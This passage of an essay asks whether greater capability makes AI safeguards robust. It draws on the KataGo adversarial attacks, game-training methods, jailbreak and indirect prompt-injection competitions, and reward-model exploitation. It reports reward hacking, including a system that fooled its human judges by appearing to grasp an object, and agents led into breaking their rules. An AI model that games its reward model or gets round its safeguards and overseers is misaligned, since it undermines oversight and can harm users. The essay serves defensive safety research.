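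The test is less realistic than playing a game. KataGo's network also receives the recent moves as input, and in these positions those moves implied that KataGo had just chosen a seemingly poor move. An attacker who could choose KataGo's moves could just make it resign. The result shows that KataGo's judgement was fragile at low search, but not that an opponent could exploit this in a real game.

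### Training against a population

Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, keep a growing list of strategies instead of only the latest one. The method repeats three steps:

1. It plays the strategies on the list against each other and records the results.
2. It calculates a mixture of them that no strategy on the list can exploit.
3. It trains a new strategy to beat this mixture and adds it to the list.

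In rock-paper-scissors, the list might begin with rock. The best response is paper, and once both are on the list, the safe choice is to play only paper. The best response to that is scissors. With all three on the list, the method mixes them equally, and no strategy can beat that mix on average.

PSRO, like fictitious play, would eventually reach an unexploitable strategy if every new strategy were a true best response. It suits the problem in Go better than ordinary self-play because it directly rewards each new strategy for finding a weakness. But Rudolph and colleagues note that each step requires solving an entire learning problem, and the method can need a great many steps.

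League training, which DeepMind used for its StarCraft II program AlphaStar, also trains agents to find weaknesses. A main agent learns to beat the whole population. Main exploiters try to beat the current main agent, and league exploiters look for weaknesses across the population. The nine rounds of attack and defence in Go resembled a very small league, with one main agent and one exploiter taking turns to train, but the final program still lost to new attacks.

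Ding's thesis includes a direct test of these methods, first published in 2024, on the fighting game Street Fighter II. Ding and coauthors trained agents with several methods, separately for the left and right sides of the screen. They then froze the highest-rated agent from each method and trained an exploiter against it, using the same standard learning algorithm for every exploiter.

| Training method | Agent's rating (left / right) | Exploiter's win rate (left / right) |
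|---|---|---|
| Against the built-in computer player only | Not reported | 99 / 99 percent |
| Fictitious self-play | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100 / 95 percent |
| Two agents learning independently | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96 / 91 percent |
| PSRO | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97 / 88 percent |
| League | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94 / 94 percent |

The league and PSRO agents were harder to exploit than the agent that had only faced the computer player, but exploiters still beat them in at least 88 percent of games. On the left side, the league agent's rating was 600 points higher than the independent learner's, but the exploiter's win rate against it was only two percentage points lower. On the right side, the league agent was slightly easier to exploit than the independent learner. Each figure comes from three training runs, and many of the differences are too small to mean much.

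People could also beat these agents fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as defending and using a low kick at the right moment.

These results are a reason not to treat a high rating as a sign of low exploitability. They are weaker evidence about what a league could do for Go, because none of the agents was close to superhuman. The game's hardest built-in opponent had ratings of 1,395 and 1,541, higher than those of most of the agents. A larger league with much more training might do better.

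### Equal strength, unequal exploitability

*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, 2026) reports a much larger gap between playing strength and exploitability in *Legends of Code and Magic*, a card game built for AI competitions. The reigning champion program, ByteRL, chooses its actions with a neural network, without search. Rubin's program samples the cards its opponent might hold, considers possible plans for its turn and estimates the outcome of each.

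Rubin's program, which uses search, won 50.5 percent of its games against ByteRL, so the two were about equally strong. Rubin then trained an attacker against a frozen copy of each, using 32 fixed decks. The attacker won 90.1 percent of games against ByteRL and 61.9 percent against Rubin's program.

The comparison is slightly uneven because the searching program considered 64 possible sets of hidden cards without knowing the opponent's deck in direct play, but considered 16 sets and knew the deck in the attack test. When it considered 64 sets and knew the deck, the attacker won 69.3 percent of games against it, still about 21 percentage points less than against ByteRL.

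Search therefore seems to have helped here, as it did against some attacks on KataGo. But the 61.9 percent comes from only one attacker. A different attacker, or one trained for longer, might do better, as KataGo's cyclic adversary did with more training.

### Regret and regularisation

Counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR, is the standard way to solve small games with hidden information, and it underlies several strong poker programs. At each decision, it tracks how much better every other action would have done, which is called the player's regret. It then plays high-regret actions more often. The average strategy approaches an equilibrium, as in fictitious play, but usually faster.

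CFR works best when the program can keep a table with separate regrets for every decision. In larger games, a neural network has to replace that table. According to Rudolph and colleagues, the most direct way to train it gives very noisy feedback, especially in long games. One later method reduces the noise but has trouble reaching all the situations that matter.

Regularised learning deals with the circling in another way. It penalises a strategy for moving too far from a reference strategy. In the version called magnetic mirror descent, each update chooses the strategy π that maximises

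E[q(A)] − α × KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) × KL(π, πₜ)

The first term is the average value of the actions that π would choose. KL measures how different two strategies are. The second term keeps π close to a reference strategy ρ, which might be random play, and the third keeps it close to the current strategy πₜ. α and η set the strength of these two terms. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner without the second term keeps cycling through the moves as it responds to its opponent. With random play as the reference, the second term makes the cycles shrink until both players choose the three moves equally often.

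Playing at random is a bad strategy in most games, so a permanent pull towards it would keep the learner from reaching an equilibrium. DeepNash, a Stratego program from DeepMind, avoids this by updating the strategy it is pulled towards. According to Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego*, the program adds a penalty for straying from a reference strategy, solves the altered game, and makes that solution the next reference. Unlike fictitious play and CFR, this method is meant to produce a final strategy that is good in itself, so the program does not have to average over old ones.

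Rudolph and colleagues compared these families of methods in 7,000 training runs on five hidden-information games, including versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. The games are small enough for the researchers to calculate exploitability exactly, but have millions of situations in which a player might have to act.

None of the methods based on fictitious play, PSRO, CFR or DeepNash's approach did better than simpler policy gradient methods, which raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. These simpler methods still used regularisation and limited the size of each update. PSRO was erratic, and in one version of Hex it found an exact equilibrium in some runs but failed in others with the same settings.

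This is better evidence than match results, because an exact calculation misses no weakness. The more elaborate methods could still win elsewhere, since Rudolph and colleagues tested mostly the original versions, stopped after 10 million steps, and used four similar games. But the study undercuts the idea that a method with an equilibrium proof will be less exploitable in practice once a neural network replaces the table.

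### The Stratego programs

Stratego is far too large for an exact calculation, so researchers have to evaluate its programs in other ways. Google DeepMind (2022) reported that DeepNash had reached an all-time top-three ranking on Gravon, an online Stratego site. Sokota and colleagues, who built a rival program, argue that this test was weak. Most strong players had left the site by then, and DeepNash's opponents did not know that they were playing a bot with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a flaw they could use again. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including losses to most of the highest-ranked players it faced.

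Sokota and colleagues' own program, Ataraxos, combines regularised self-play with search. Zewe (2026), in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, reports that *Nature* published the work on September 30, 2026. Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1 of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history.

The match gave Niemeijer some chance to exploit the program. He knew it would not adapt to him, he had three weeks to prepare between games, and he earned an extra $100 for each win. In Barrage, a shorter version of the game, he played 50 games against Ataraxos without search and then 50 against the version with search. He lost the first series 26 to 21 and the second 31 to 14, with a few draws in each. His experience from the first series did not help him enough to offset the search.

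Sokota and colleagues do not appear to have trained an adversary against Ataraxos or otherwise estimated its exploitability. A champion looking for weaknesses is a harder test than an unsuspecting opponent, but can't replace a trained adversary, which was needed to find a reliable way to beat KataGo. The code for Ataraxos is public and its training cost less than $8,000, so other researchers could probably afford to train an adversary against it.

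The team's experiments with search suggest a risk for programs that model every opponent as themselves. Ataraxos looks ahead by letting its own network play both sides. Normally, a penalty keeps its final choice close to what the network would have played without search. When the team removed this penalty, the program's rating fell from 2,218 to 1,733, below its rating of 2,095 without any search. The team attributes the drop to the search having learned to exploit quirks of its own network that other opponents did not share.

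### Have these methods been tried on Go?

The closest attempt is *Student of Games* (2021), which describes a single program for Go, chess, poker and the hidden-movement game Scotland Yard. Its search is designed to find an approximate equilibrium even when information is hidden. Its developers measured low exploitability in small games but could not calculate it for Go, and nobody seems to have published an attempt to train an adversary against the program in Go.

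Nobody appears to have trained a superhuman program for full-size Go with PSRO, a large league or DeepNash's method and then attacked it with a new adversary. CFR and regularised learning seem less promising, because they mainly address the need to mix strategies when information is hidden. They would not by themselves make large rings appear more often in training. PSRO and leagues could, but only if their exploiters found rings. Finding them took the original cyclic adversary hundreds of GPU-days, and a league would need many exploiters that each found something different.

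## Does greater capability close exploitable flaws in AI safeguards?

Many AI systems rely on safeguards, components that should stop the system from doing harm. A safeguard can be a classifier that screens requests, a reward model that scores a system's answers during training, or a second model that oversees the first. People working on AI safety have often assumed that such components will become hard to exploit as AI grows more capable. The results from Go are evidence against this assumption, and the argument from them runs as follows:

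1. Safeguards are often learned models, and developers judge them mainly by how well they do on typical inputs.
2. People who want to get past a safeguard search for inputs on which it fails. Training a model against a safeguard amounts to a similar search.
3. Good results on typical inputs do not guarantee that a system will withstand such a search. Go programs kept exploitable flaws even when they were far stronger than any human.
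4. Go was a favourable case for robustness, so other systems will probably keep such flaws too.
5. Greater capability will therefore not by itself close exploitable flaws in safeguards.

KataGo is enough to show that a very capable system can still be easy to exploit. But Go alone cannot show how common the problem is, so the argument depends heavily on whether Go really was a favourable case.

### Was Go a favourable case?

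Tseng and colleagues give several reasons to expect that robustness should be easier to achieve in Go than in other AI systems. When the team did its work, Go programs were much further above human level than image classifiers and language models were. An attacker in Go can choose only from the legal moves, while someone attacking a language model can send it almost any text. Go is also a contest with one clear goal, so becoming harder to exploit is part of playing well.

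In image recognition, making a classifier more robust has usually made it less accurate. Adam Gleave, who worked on the attacks on KataGo, calls this loss of accuracy a "robustness tax" in the essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). At the time, the best ordinary classifier labelled 91 percent of images correctly on a standard test. A leading robust classifier could guarantee a correct label for only 77.8 percent, and only against tiny changes to the image. For changes three times as large, still invisible to people, the figure fell to 54.6 percent. Similarly, a stricter filter for harmful requests also blocks more harmless ones.

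In other ways, a safeguard's task is easier than KataGo's. KataGo has to choose a move in every position, and one lost group can decide the game. A safeguard can refuse an unusual request or refer it to a person. Gleave adds that it may be enough to prevent catastrophic mistakes and accept minor ones. Suppose a reward model for a self-driving car gives 1 point for reaching the destination and subtracts 10 for a crash, but mistakenly gives 3 for circling the block whenever someone has put certain stickers on the road signs. An attacker could use this flaw to annoy the passengers but not to cause a fatal crash.

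Go was therefore a favourable case for robustness in most respects, but not all. The failures there suggest that robustness will be hard to achieve elsewhere, but they do not show that every safeguard must fail.

### From KataGo to a reward model

The parts of the Go attack have counterparts in attacks on safeguards:

| | Attack on KataGo | Outsider attacking a classifier | Training against a reward model |
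|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | KataGo | The classifier | The reward model |
| Adversary | A program trained to beat KataGo | A person, perhaps with an AI model's help | The model in training |
| Access | The network's output for any position | Often only whether a request gets through | A score for every answer |
| Cost of the search | 2,223 GPU-days for the original cyclic attack | Time, computing and failed attempts | Almost nothing beyond the planned training |
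| Successful exploit | A won game | A harmful request that gets through | A high score for a bad answer |

Developers often train a language model by asking people to compare answers, then training a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. The main model then answers many prompts, and training pushes it towards answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model overrates some kind of bad answer, training will push the main model towards giving such answers. The main model does not need to intend to deceive anyone, just as KataGo's adversary did not need to know why rings worked.

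Gleave calls the reward model a helper and is more worried about flaws in helpers than in the main system, because an exploited helper can teach the main system the wrong goals. This has already happened on a small scale. Reward models have given high scores to gibberish, so developers usually penalise the main model for straying too far from its starting point. In another case, a system learned to fool the people judging it by appearing to have grasped an object.

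The essay subjectively rates the risk of several uses of a helper, based on whether the main system could exploit the helper and whether it has an incentive to.

| Use of the helper | Ability to exploit it | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model that scores the main system | Medium | High | High |
| AI-assisted oversight, such as debate between models | Medium | High | High |
| Copying demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
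| Copies of an imitating model answering one another's questions | High | Low | Medium |
| Tool that audits the main system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Auditing is less risky because the main system receives no score from the tool and cannot be trained against it. But if an expensive model fails an audit, the company will probably adjust the training and try again rather than discard the model, and each new attempt gives the model another chance to pass for the wrong reason. Gleave compares this to how Pelrine adapted the cyclic attack to Leela Zero after only a few games of trial and error.

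### Can people correct a reward model in time?

KataGo could not learn from its losses while the adversary trained, but developers can keep updating a reward model. A commenter on the essay argued that this makes ordinary training with human feedback fairly tolerant of flaws. If the main model finds an exploit, the people rating its answers mark the bad ones down, and the reward model learns from those ratings. The reward model only has to be roughly right about the answers the main model currently gives, rather than withstand every possible attack. On this view, a less robust reward model needs more human feedback, and larger models have tended to need less.

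Gleave partly agreed, but thought this could require an enormous amount of feedback. People might need to supply only a modest number of corrections if the reward model learns a general lesson from each one, but they might have to correct most exploits one by one if it learns only about the particular exploit. Gleave also saw no reason for this indirect form of adversarial training to work better than the deliberate kind, which had left models vulnerable.

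The nine rounds of attack and defence in Go support parts of both positions. Each victim quickly learned to stop the attack it trained on, as the commenter would expect, but its defence worked poorly against new attacks. The commenter's case is strongest when people can recognise a bad answer, because they can then correct an exploit soon after it appears. It is weaker for work that people cannot judge well, which is also where developers most want to use AI overseers. Gleave worried about models trained to do much better than people, because that takes long training and fresh human ratings would cost too much.

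### KataGo was not built to be robust

Wu trained KataGo to play well, not to withstand attackers, so its flaws might reveal little about a system designed to be robust. Tseng and colleagues saw this as a reason for hope, but new attacks beat all three defences they studied.

Nobody has designed a superhuman Go program for robustness from the start and then attacked it, so a better design might still resist attack. That would not change the main conclusion, because if developers have to design for robustness, they cannot rely on capability to provide it.

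### Was the test too generous to the attacker?

The original cyclic adversary played about a million training games, and the versions of KataGo it faced were never trained against its attacks. A company that runs a safeguard on its own servers can limit requests, close suspicious accounts and update the safeguard. Few real attackers could query such a safeguard as freely as the researchers queried KataGo.

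These limits help, but attackers can share what they find. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a month-long competition in which nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 language models. The models acted as agents, with access to tools such as email or a shop's ordering system. Of about 1.8 million attempts, more than 62,000 got a model to break its rules. The researchers then tried a selection of the successful attacks on 19 models, including some not in the competition. Most models broke the rules in nearly all of the 44 scenarios within 10 to 100 attempts.

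A later competition, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), tested whether instructions hidden in emails, web pages or code could take control of an agent. Attacks that had beaten the most robust model, Claude Opus 4.5, worked on each of the other models between 44 and 81 percent of the time. But none of the attacks collected from one of the weakest models worked on Opus 4.5. This gives some support to the objection, since an attacker who can practise only on a weak model may fail against a strong one.

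The objection is much weaker for a reward model. Training requires a score for every answer, so the developer cannot limit the main model's queries without limiting the training.

### Would a general model notice the danger?

KataGo's network is small compared with language models and was trained only on Go. It misjudged rings of stones partly because they were rare in its training. A general model has learned about many subjects and can reason through unfamiliar cases, so it might detect that something was wrong.

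Go gives us reason to be cautious about assuming that greater capability closes exploitable flaws in AI safeguards. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* says its author had been certain that strong programs understood basic ideas such as liberties and living groups, because Go has so few of them. But KataGo had learned something similar that worked in almost every game and failed when groups of stones formed rings. A language model can also seem to understand an idea because it gives good results on typical inputs.

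Recent agents do not reliably notice when something is wrong with their information. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave ten frontier models professional and software tasks, then removed, added to or falsified some of the information they needed. Every model did worse, and scores fell by an average of about 22 percent on one set of tasks and 26 percent on the other. The team also studied 30 failures by DeepSeek-V4-Flash on tasks it had completed with the original information. The model rarely questioned the altered information and often passed the error along without checking it.

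These were ordinary errors, not attacks, and nobody searched for the most damaging change. The team chose DeepSeek-V4-Flash for closer study because it had the largest drop on the first set of tasks, 47 percent. GPT-5.6-Sol dropped by less than 6 percent on the same tasks, so the best models may notice much more.

Reasoning for longer helps against some attacks, but *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that it adds more robustness when the parts of an attacked input are closer to the training data. This is a problem for the objection, which assumes that reasoning helps with unfamiliar cases.

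Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that longer reasoning also protected smaller, open models. But when attackers could see the reasoning, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust.

The most encouraging results come from *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). The researchers let two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reason for longer without training them against the attacks. In many of the tests, the share of attacks that succeeded fell towards zero. Some of the attacked inputs were very unlike the models' training data, so the improvement did not come only from recognising attacks seen in training.

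Those tests mostly had clear rules and one right answer, such as the solution to an arithmetic problem. Results were mixed when the rules were ambiguous. Even people may disagree, for example, about how much detail is harmful in an answer about plagiarism. Attackers found ambiguous requests like this, and longer reasoning did not reliably stop these attacks. Zaremba and colleagues point out that a model can apply a rule correctly only if the rule covers the case and the model has access to it.

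Reasoning helped less in the competition that Zou and colleagues studied, which was closer to real use. It made Claude 3.7 Sonnet only slightly more robust, and longer reasoning hardly helped o3-mini. General reasoning is an advantage that KataGo lacked, but developers cannot rely on it to catch every unfamiliar attack.

### Is it enough to raise the price?

A safe is secure enough if opening it costs more than its contents are worth. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to language models in *Risk Under Pressure*. They argue that defenders should try to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers, and they measure robustness by the computation an attack needs to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests.

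By this measure, larger models were harder to attack, but how much harder depended on the method. Moving from a model with 0.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, to one with 7 billion meant that the most computation-heavy attack needed about 20 times as much computation, while the least computation-heavy attack needed only 2.8 times as much. Much of the twentyfold increase comes from the computation needed to run the larger model, which has 14 times as many parameters, and not from greater resistance.

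An attacker will usually choose the cheapest method that works, so the smaller increase matters more. The researchers also found that attacks developed on one model sometimes worked on another, so an attacker can practise on a model that is cheaper to run. Within a single model, the cost varied by a factor of up to about five between kinds of harm, so the cheapest attack can cost much less than the average.

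KataGo's defences also made attacks harder to develop, but much less so for an attacker who could start from an earlier adversarial program. Once someone has developed an attack, other people can often reuse it with almost no effort, as Pelrine and other players did.

Making flaws harder to exploit still helps against people with little money, time or skill. Gleave notes that major operating systems almost certainly contain serious flaws, but that most attackers can no longer find one. The added difficulty offers less protection against a government, or where one successful attack could do enormous damage. It does little to protect a reward model, because the developer's normal training itself searches for flaws.

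### Don't humans have blind spots too?

People fall for scams, and some cult members have given up their possessions or even their lives. Society copes with exploitable people, so it might also cope with exploitable AI. It would be unreasonable to demand that a safeguard have no exploitable flaws, since the human supervisor it replaces has many.

But people, unlike a fixed program, often notice that something has gone wrong and change what they do. People also differ from one another, so a trick that fools one guard may not fool the next, whereas a company may run thousands of copies of the same safeguard, all with the same flaw.

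Humans may also seem more robust than they are because nobody can test them for weaknesses as thoroughly as they can test an AI system. As Gleave points out, experiments on people are expensive and the brain is hard to inspect. If someone could try a million tricks on a copy of a security guard that didn't learn between attempts, they might find a human equivalent of the cyclic attack.

The comparison suggests that safeguards should be able to learn from attacks while in use. But an attacker could then feed the safeguard misleading examples. The first attack may also succeed before the safeguard can learn from it, which is acceptable in a board game but not where a single failure would be catastrophic.

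### Does capability alone bring robustness?

People who expect progress in AI to solve the problem may mean that capable systems become robust without special effort, that capability makes deliberate defences work better, or that defenders will improve faster than attackers. The first claim has the least evidence to support it.

Xu and colleagues found that more capable models tended to lose less when their information was faulty. The three most capable lost less than half as much as the others on average. But the overall link was weak, and with only ten models it could have arisen by chance. Two DeepSeek models that differed by one point on a capability index lost 4 and 47 percent on the same tasks. A model's rank on one set of tasks barely predicted its rank on the other.

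Newer models are not always harder to attack. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compares three Anthropic models, using thousands of harmful requests and two kinds of automated attack. The attacks succeeded 2.7 percent of the time against Fable 5, 5.8 percent against Opus 4.8, and 8.2 percent against Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. All three models resisted most attacks, but the update from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 seems to have made these attacks easier.

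In the competition on hidden instructions, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 between these rates and the models' scores on a test of difficult science questions. The correlation was not statistically significant, and it implies that differences in capability account for only about a tenth of the variation in success rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85 percent on the science test, but attacks succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini.

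The pattern was clearer among models from the same company. Attacks succeeded 1.3 percent of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0 percent against the more capable Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5 percent against Opus 4.5. Greater capability could explain this, but so could differences in safety training. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the organisers have since repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, so these figures describe an older generation of models.

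*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) gives some evidence that greater capability helps close such flaws. In its tests, models had to learn a task from examples in the prompt, some of which had the wrong label. Among models that could do the task at all, larger ones generally tolerated more wrong labels. But no attacker searched for wrong labels that would fool a particular model, so the result is closer to ordinary reliability than to the kind of robustness KataGo lacked.

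Capability and robustness were weakly related in the 2025 competition, as they were in the later one. GPT-4.5 was about ten times as large as GPT-4o and more capable, but Zou and colleagues did not find it correspondingly harder to attack.

Safety training complicates these comparisons between commercial models, because companies may give their most capable models the most protection. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, avoided this by testing models with no safety training. They used models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters and trained them for simple classification tasks such as recognising spam. On the task of telling positive film reviews from negative ones, an attack that succeeded nearly every time against the smallest model in one family worked less than 20 percent of the time against the largest. On the spam task,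 however, a model more than 50 times as large as another was easier to attack. On a task that involved comparing word lengths, size made no difference.

Greater capability therefore seems to help on average, but not reliably enough to assume that a particular safeguard is robust because its underlying model is strong.

### Does capability make deliberate defence work better?

There is better evidence for this claim. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* reports that models that are already robust, for example because of adversarial training, gain the most from extra reasoning. Longer reasoning, a general improvement, therefore adds to the robustness that a deliberate defence provides.

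Howe and colleagues trained models of different sizes to resist attacks. In each round, they attacked the current model, added the new attacks to a collection, and trained the model on both attacked and ordinary examples. On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from above 90 percent to below 20 percent within five rounds. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, although each round took more computation.

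Larger models also kept most of their protection when the team changed the attack slightly, while smaller models improved slowly or stopped improving. But a bigger change to the attack defeated models of every size. KataGo has a similar weakness against unfamiliar kinds of ring.

Safety training can also make a model more vulnerable to some attacks. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested three kinds of attack on a model before and after safety training. Two became less successful, but the success rate of the third rose from 36 to 67 percent. They also followed another model through three stages of training after its initial version. An attack succeeded on 50 percent of harmful requests after the first stage and 90 percent after the last. Later training apparently weakened the protection from earlier training, so developers need to test the model they release, not just an earlier version.

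### Do defenders gain faster than attackers?

A safeguard can improve every year and still become easier to defeat if attackers improve faster. The most direct measurements come from Howe and colleagues, who compared how much computation each side needed. Their results roughly follow the formula

A = k × D^s

where D is the computation spent on defensive training, A is the computation an attacker needs to succeed 2 percent of the time, and k and s are constants for a given model. If s were 1, the attacker would have to double its computation whenever the defender did. In the experiments, s was below 1 for every model size. If it were one half, for example, a defender who spent four times as much would force the attacker to spend only twice as much.

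However, the attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew. If this trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more resources than defending it. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from small models, simple tasks and a few standard attacks. The adversarially trained models had at most about 12 billion parameters, and a new kind of attack would shift the balance back towards the attacker.

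Other apparent gains for defenders may appear only because the tests reused old attacks. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a collection of successful attacks, the attacks worked 45 percent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 percent on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. But nobody in that competition had searched for new attacks on Gemini 3 Pro. KataGo's defended networks also looked safe until researchers trained new adversaries against them.

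Defences for language models have also proved vulnerable. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Nasr and colleagues designed new attacks for 12 recent defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time, although the defences' developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that testers regularly miss flaws before a model's release. A failure to find a working attack may therefore reflect the testers' limits as much as the model's robustness.

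Gleave expects more capable AI to help both defenders and attackers. Companies will spend more on defence once large parts of the economy depend on AI, and AI systems may do some of the research. Attackers will also have more to gain, and can use AI to look for flaws.

The balance between attackers and defenders could still shift suddenly. For most of history, codebreakers kept up with codemakers. The Data Encryption Standard, introduced in 1975, was broken in 1999, but its 2001 successor was still considered secure in practice when Gleave wrote more than two decades later. A comparable discovery might make AI systems robust, but cryptographers did not achieve that security just by making the old ciphers bigger.

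### Designs that allow for failure

If safeguards are likely to retain some exploitable flaws, developers can try to limit the damage. Gleave calls this fault-tolerant alignment and considers it more promising than trying to make every component robust. For example, if a tool is used only to audit the main system, that system should not be able to query it, and developers should keep its results out of training.

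A reward model cannot be separated in this way, but developers can limit how strongly training optimizes against it. One method is to have people correct the reward model, return the main model to an earlier version, and repeat the training with the corrected scores, so that the main model keeps nothing it learned from the exploit. The method still works if the reward model is fooled once, as long as people notice and the same trick does not work again. Gleave expects this to need much more human feedback than ordinary training.

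Developers can also use several safeguards, so that an attack has to defeat all of them. This works best when the safeguards have different weaknesses. Zou and colleagues found that models from the same company tended to fail on the same attacks, so a second model from the same family may add little protection. Even a very different design may not be enough, since the Go transformer misjudged rings too. Gleave therefore recommends combining different methods, such as testing a model's behavior with attacks and examining its internal workings, instead of relying on several similar models.
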